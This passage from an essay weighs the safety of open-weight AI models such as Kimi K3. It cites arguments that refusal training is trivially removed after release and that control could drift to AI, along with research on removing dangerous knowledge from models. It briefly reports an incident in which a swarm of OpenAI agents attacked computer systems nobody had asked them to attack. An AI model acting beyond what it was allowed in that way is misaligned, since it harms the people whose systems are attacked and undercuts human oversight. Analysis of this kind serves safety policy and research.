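Investors seem to have thought K3 threatened other Chinese developers more than it threatened Anthropic. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu, which makes GLM, fell 35% and those of MiniMax fell 17%, while futures tied to Anthropic's expected stock market listing fell 1.8%. Taboga warns that other news was also moving prices, including a fall in chip stocks and the war with Iran. He attributes the difference to Zhipu and MiniMax mostly selling models, whereas larger American companies also have finished products, established customers and the capacity to serve them. Anthropic responded a few days later by releasing Claude Opus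 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The August 2026 dispute

In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei returned to the question of who owns the chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) gives the date. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had argued that people who think AI is dangerous can either concentrate it in a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible. Baker preferred to spread it.

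Amodei called this a false choice. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because models get better with more computing power. He wrote that open weights "do help some" but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He thought these were roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware companies. In his view, rules that constrain the biggest developers and leave room for smaller ones would do more to spread power.

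TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized The Decoder's report, described several replies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared open AI to the printing press and the internet, which spread knowledge and made people more capable. He said societies need AI systems with different values for the same reason they need a diverse press. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, wrote nine replies. He argued that reviewing models before release would create an "AI licensing office" with long queues and cause America to fall behind China. Baker said the argument was already over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had backed open models.

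Sacks and Baker were mostly answering Amodei's case for regulation. LeCun's reply bears more directly on the chips, because a university or a small country could adapt an open model to its own language and values with far fewer chips than the model's maker used, just as a newspaper can offer a different view without owning the biggest printing press.

The market for K3 also suggests that Amodei defined the group of chip owners too narrowly. K3's hosts include Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean, none of which is a frontier lab or a chipmaker. They can all sell a model close to the frontier, and if one of them raises its price or refuses a customer, the customer can switch to another. Amodei's argument is stronger for training. None of these hosts made K3, and if Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, they could keep selling K3 but would have to wait for someone else with enough chips to train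 a better model.

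## Whether openness matters for safety

Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3 now that it has published the weights. This benefits customers, because nobody can switch off their copy, but it also means that K3 will remain available if someone later finds that it is good at helping with attacks. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but that they also remove the gatekeeper who might have stopped a criminal.

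Amodei has discussed this side of openness several times since 2023, and some of his statements seem to conflict.

### From the Senate to the July 2026 position paper

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about open-source models, including Meta's LLaMA. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and he was not sure he objected to them. But he worried about the next few years, and thought developers were "going down a very dangerous path" by releasing larger and larger models. He saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI could supply the expertise that most would-be biological attackers lack.

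He also explained that release mattered because a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, change what the model will do and cut off a user, but can do none of this after releasing it.

On ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei sounded less worried. He called the security difference between open and closed models "overblown" because he thought a model's power mattered more.

By July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed a ban in his position paper for Anthropic, dated 27 July, and separated two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He wrote that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a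 developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their makers' intentions. He thought open weights "potentially" carry a higher risk of both than closed ones, because they are very difficult to monitor or fit with guardrails and nobody can recall them.

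These statements are consistent if openness matters a great deal for safety, but only above some threshold of capability. Suppose a model can draft discharge letters but would give an attacker nothing they couldn't find in a library. Keeping its weights closed would protect nobody. Now suppose a model could guide an amateur through an attack that today requires a specialist. Its developer has a strong reason to monitor who uses it, and can't do so after publishing the weights.

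"Overblown" was still a poor word for this, because Amodei opposed the release of a powerful model as much as its theft. He used "red herring" about business, and applying it to the safety of the strongest models would also be wrong.

Amodei's view of who bears the burden of proof seems to have changed. In 2023 he told senators that there might be ways to release models with guardrails that are harder to get around, but he called this a much harder problem and said they should challenge the advocates of open release to solve it. In 2026 he wrote that whether open models pose more risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Advocates of openness would find the 2026 position much easier to accept.

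### What a developer gives up by publishing

Zvi Mowshowitz made the safety case against open release in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek's r1*. He was writing before the ChinaTalk interview and was not replying to Amodei's "red herring" remark, but he disagreed with the idea behind it. He argued that a release and the altered versions that follow are permanent. In his view, no known method of training a model to behave well survives retraining by other people, so anyone who publishes a model also publishes a version that will do whatever its user asks.

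Mowshowitz relied on a capability threshold too. He wrote that the only known defence was that models, including R1, were not yet capable enough to cause the worst harms, and he told readers not to panic about R1. But he showed why it would be hard to judge whether a model is below the threshold.

A model can become more capable after its release. Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had spent perhaps $2 million to $3 million on computing to turn V3 into R1, an estimate he got from Claude. If that is roughly right, publishing a model like V3 more or less means publishing the reasoning model that others can make from it. The developer of a closed model can improve it too, but can test the new version before offering it to anyone. Someone testing an open model at release would have to predict what well-funded outsiders could turn it into a year later.

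Mowshowitz also worried that people could lose control to AI without anyone having bad intentions. If anyone can run very capable models, businesses and governments may feel they have to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, until people control very little. Testing a single model would not reveal this danger, because it comes from everyone using such models at once. Closed models sold to competing businesses could create much of the same pressure, but a government could still restrain a few closed developers. Mowshowitz argued that it would have no reasonable place to intervene once a model's weights were released.

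### Safeguards in published weights

The strength of these objections depends on whether developers can build safeguards that keep working after release. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and Mowshowitz calls removing the refusals "trivial". Companies that host closed models can add separate programs that screen requests and answers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without them.

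Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model seems to work better than adding safeguards after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far better than models with such safeguards did. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied with a request.

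Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version for trusted virologists has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AE Studio working with Anthropic, describes a way to avoid this by adding a compartment to the model for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology text updates only the virology compartment and leaves the general weights fixed. The developer can later delete the compartment or keep it for trusted users. The researchers used four compartments, each of which can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

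According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a compartment from a model removed an ability about as well as never training on the subject. Restoring the ability with a small amount of further training was also about as hard as in models whose training data had been filtered to exclude the subject. The researchers tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the protection became relatively harder to get around as the models grew.

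These are early results. K3 has over 500 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show how well they would perform real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The company warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

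In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed that a model can learn most of the skills needed for hacking by becoming superhuman at coding. If he is right, developers would struggle to remove the hacking ability without making the model worse at coding, which many customers pay for. Most of those customers would hardly miss advanced virology, so developers may learn to publish strong models that are safe on biology well before they can do the same for hacking.

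### Compute and leaks

Lambert wrote his article in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered to only a few partners. Some people feared what would happen when an open model became as capable. Lambert replied that an attacker needs much more than the weights, including tools that let the model act and enough chips to run it. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 Nvidia H100s, costing around $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to treat his figures as facts. Far fewer people could afford this than could download the file. He thought such a model would make the best attackers stronger, but would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

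Amodei uses the same premise about hosting to argue that open models threaten his business less than people think, and Lambert uses it to argue that they also threaten everyone else less.

The premise has limits in both cases. A price of $10,000 a day would stop most teenagers, but a government could easily pay it, and so could a successful criminal gang that needed the model for a week. Bengio warned the senators in 2023 that bad actors would not need "huge amounts of compute" to take advantage of such systems. Someone who uses K3 through a host doesn't need any chips. Hosts can monitor their customers and refuse some, much as Anthropic can, so they gain some of the control that Moonshot gave up, but an attacker can look for the least careful host.

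Lambert accepted that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model becomes morally grey. He also welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match those of closed laboratories, which he thought struck a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem. Defenders can use that time to repair software. Epoch AI later estimated the delay at 6 to 7 months on cyber tests, so defenders may have only the low end of Lambert's range.

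Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open models the mildest of the risks. In a reply to Amodei on his blog, antirez, he pointed out that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and the wrong goals could leak it. Developers publish open models after testing them, and after similarly capable models have been available through APIs for some time. The public might have had no chance to prepare for a leaked model.

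Sanfilippo also expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, during a test or because of a staff mistake. Keeping a model's weights private would not prevent such an accident. Amodei has since used a case of this kind to argue for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

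Sanfilippo gives good reasons to protect laboratories better, but they don't show that releasing models is safe. A thief might keep a stolen model secret, while anyone can download a published one. Sanfilippo also thinks developers can make open models safer by leaving out certain branches of science, because a user can fit only a limited amount of the missing knowledge into a request. *Deep Ignorance* supports the claim that leaving out knowledge makes models safer. But it also finds that models can use dangerous information supplied to them, which is a reason for caution about how much protection the limit on requests provides.

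### Whether openness helps defenders

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), many technology companies made the more ambitious argument that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety.

Reports differ on who was behind the letter. Fortune (2026) described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributed it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had shared it in his first post on X. Microsoft's copy names no author.

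The reported number of signers varies too, because companies kept joining. A second Fortune (2026) article counted 25 on the first day, Willison gave 235 on 2 August, and a later copy lists about 270. Google and OpenAI joined during the first weekend, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signers acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that many teams can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, as customers of Fable 5 had discovered in June.

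Sanfilippo gave the example of people who maintain open-source software, who will find fewer bugs if AI companies leave them out of their cybersecurity programmes. Determined attackers may get access to the best models anyway, or train open ones for attacks. A strong open model could help these maintainers.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. For example, he wrote, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

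The letter discusses cybersecurity but not biology, so both sides may be right about their own example. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of computers within a day, though many owners will be slow to install it. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. The same open model could be good for cybersecurity and dangerous in biology, but its developer would have to make a single decision about whether to publish it.

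### Chips, distillation and testing

Amodei proposed three measures that he thought would do more good than a ban. He argued that the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against "industrial-scale" distillation. He also argued that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release.

Amodei meant the chip controls mainly to counter the danger from authoritarian governments, but he also expected them to help against misuse by slowing the training of models outside the reach of American law.

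Amodei's position on distillation became tougher between 2025 and July 2026. In 2025 he discussed it on ChinaTalk mostly as a technical problem. He said distilled models tend to share the mannerisms of the models they learned from, and he hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. He would not say whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. By July 2026 he wanted government policies to deter distillation, arguing that it lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

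The letter's signers defended distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. They objected only to unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which they wanted to counter with targeted legal and commercial measures. Amodei said he supported the same approach. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much distillation counts as industrial-scale, and whether a company that pays for another model's outputs may train on them.

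Testing addresses misuse most directly. Amodei wants the testing requirement to apply to open and closed models alike, but the same model might reasonably pass as a closed service and fail as a download. A closed host can screen requests, ban customers and repair faulty safeguards after release. Someone testing an open model should probably assume that users will remove its safeguards. Testing would also have to be global, as Amodei acknowledged, because people everywhere can download an untested model published in one country. He thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons because that was in its own interest.

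In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among democratic countries to limit the pace of AI development, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still supported export controls on chips. Evaluators and speed limits could affect a model long before its developer decides whether to publish the weights.

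Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic commercially, because chip controls and action on distillation would hold back the Chinese developers whose open models compete with Claude. Nvidia complained of "regulatory capture against open source" in 2025, and Axios reported that David Sacks and others made a similar accusation when Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal". He had opposed the ban, which is some evidence that he is sincere.

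His critics have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that host open models, and it could sell more to China without the export controls that Amodei supports. Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean, which all sell access to K3, signed the letter supporting open weights. It is harder to explain by self-interest alone why Google and OpenAI signed it, since their most important products at the time were closed models.
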